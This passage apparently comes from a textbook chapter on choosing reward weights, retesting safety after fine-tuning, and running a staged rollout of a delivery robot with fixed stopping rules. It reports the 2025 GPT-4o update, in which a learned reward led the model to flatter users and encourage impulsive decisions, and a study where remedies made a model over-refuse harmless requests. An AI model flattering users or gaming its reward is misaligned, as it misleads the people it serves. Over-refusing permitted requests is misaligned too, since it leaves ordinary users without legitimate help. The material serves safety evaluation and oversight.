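The harmless requests resembled dangerous ones, so these refusal rates overstate how often the model would refuse ordinary users. Still, a developer who tracked only harmful answers would have chosen the first remedy and made the model far less useful. Scores on the three tasks barely changed, so they would not have revealed this problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried only weights of 0 and 1 for each term, and a weight of 0.2 on teaching responses might have given a much better balance.

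They also tracked a pattern inside the models that earlier work had linked to refusing. How well a remedy preserved this pattern was a poor guide to safe behaviour, because models given the remedy that distorted it more also answered fewer harmful requests. After fine-tuning, developers should test what the model does, including outcomes they did not mean to change.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that, across several models, adding safety examples did not reliably preserve safety through continued fine-tuning. Developers should therefore repeat the safety tests after every round of training, whichever remedy they used.

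### Learned rewards and moving weights

Training on a learned reward tends to push the policy towards whatever the reward gets wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining flattery. The model began to validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

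This is the same problem as in the robot's one-at-a-time sweep, where neither weight mattered until both rose together. OpenAI's launch process did not test for flattery. Its small user trials measured whether people liked the model, which is close to what the new reward encouraged, so a good result was weak evidence. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A measure kept out of training would have been more informative. If the learned reward keeps rising while the independent measure is flat or falling, the designers should stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

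Feedback from a deployed policy covers only what that policy does. If Medium goes into service, the designers will collect plenty of data on wide passes and almost none on close ones. They will not learn whether Fast's close passes frighten or hurt people, and retraining on the new records can only refine what they already know about Medium. Testing Fast on the street would endanger the people the council wanted to protect. Recordings of couriers and cyclists, or staged passes with volunteers, could fill some of the gap at less risk.

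People can also choose weights that favour a policy they already prefer. At w = 0.35, Medium beats Fast by 0.01. An operator who prefers Fast could argue for 0.32, where Fast wins by 0.008, and nobody could call 0.32 unreasonable. The operator could also make the same change less visibly, through the choice of units or of which parameter to fix at 1.

The best protection against choosing weights to favour a policy is to write down the range of weights, the reasons for it and the decision rule before anyone sees which policy scores highest. Designers will sometimes learn something from watching a policy that justifies changing a weight. They should then record the reason in terms of outcomes, such as a finding that close passes make blind pedestrians step into the road, and also report the result under the old weights. A reason that makes sense only to someone who knows which policy it favours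 shouldn't count.

### A staged rollout with fixed stopping rules

The designers can learn how often the robot hurts people only by using it, not from questions or fine-tuning, so they should expand its use in stages and decide beforehand what would make them stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that couriers on foot injure a pedestrian once in 50,000 deliveries and that the council has set a limit of one very close pass in 1,000 trips.

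| Stage | Setting | Trips | Condition for moving on | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few quiet streets, attendant beside the robot | 4,750 | At most one very close pass | Fewer than 1 very close pass in 1,000 trips |
| 2 | The same district, remote attendant | 47,500 | At most one injury | Fewer than 1 injury in 10,000 trips |
| 3 | The whole city | 237,000 | At most one injury | Fewer injuries than couriers cause |

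The trip numbers come from the factor of about 4.7 for a test that allows one event, as in the calculation for road deaths. A robot exactly at the stage 1 limit would average 4.75 very close passes over the stage and get through only 5% of the time. A robot with a fifth of that rate would get through about 75% of the time. These conditions are strict because the people on the pavement didn't agree to the test.

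The designers also need a rule for stopping early. In stage 1 they might halt at the tenth very close pass. This rule would wrongly halt a robot exactly at the limit about 2% of the time and correctly halt one at three times the limit about 90% of the time. In stages 2 and 3 they can stop at the second injury, because the robot can no longer meet the condition. Stopping then also prevents most of the nearly five injuries that a robot no safer than a courier would cause if stage 3 ran to the end.

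Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence of safety. If the designers adjust the policy after each failure and start again, a robot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least once is about 14% over three attempts and more than half over fourteen. The designers should fix the number of attempts in advance and define when an update counts as a new policy whose record starts from zero. A reasonable criterion is whether any outcome has changed by more than it varies between training seeds.

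With one or two injuries in the rollout's nearly 300,000 trips, the designers can put an upper bound on the injury rate but can't tell whether clearance predicts injuries. Operators in several cities could pool their records of near misses and injuries to find out. Until then, the designers should keep the limit on close passes even if the injury count is low, since a low count wouldn't show that the limit is unnecessary.

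Someone outside the team that built the robot should have the authority to apply the stopping rules, and the rules should cover signals that are hard to quantify. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, and said it would sometimes add an optional early test phase. OpenAI had rolled out the update over about two days, taken two more to conclude that something was wrong, and then needed around 24 hours to restore the earlier version. That is too slow for robots on a pavement, so each one should carry the last approved policy and be able to switch back to it, or stop where it is safe to do so, within seconds.
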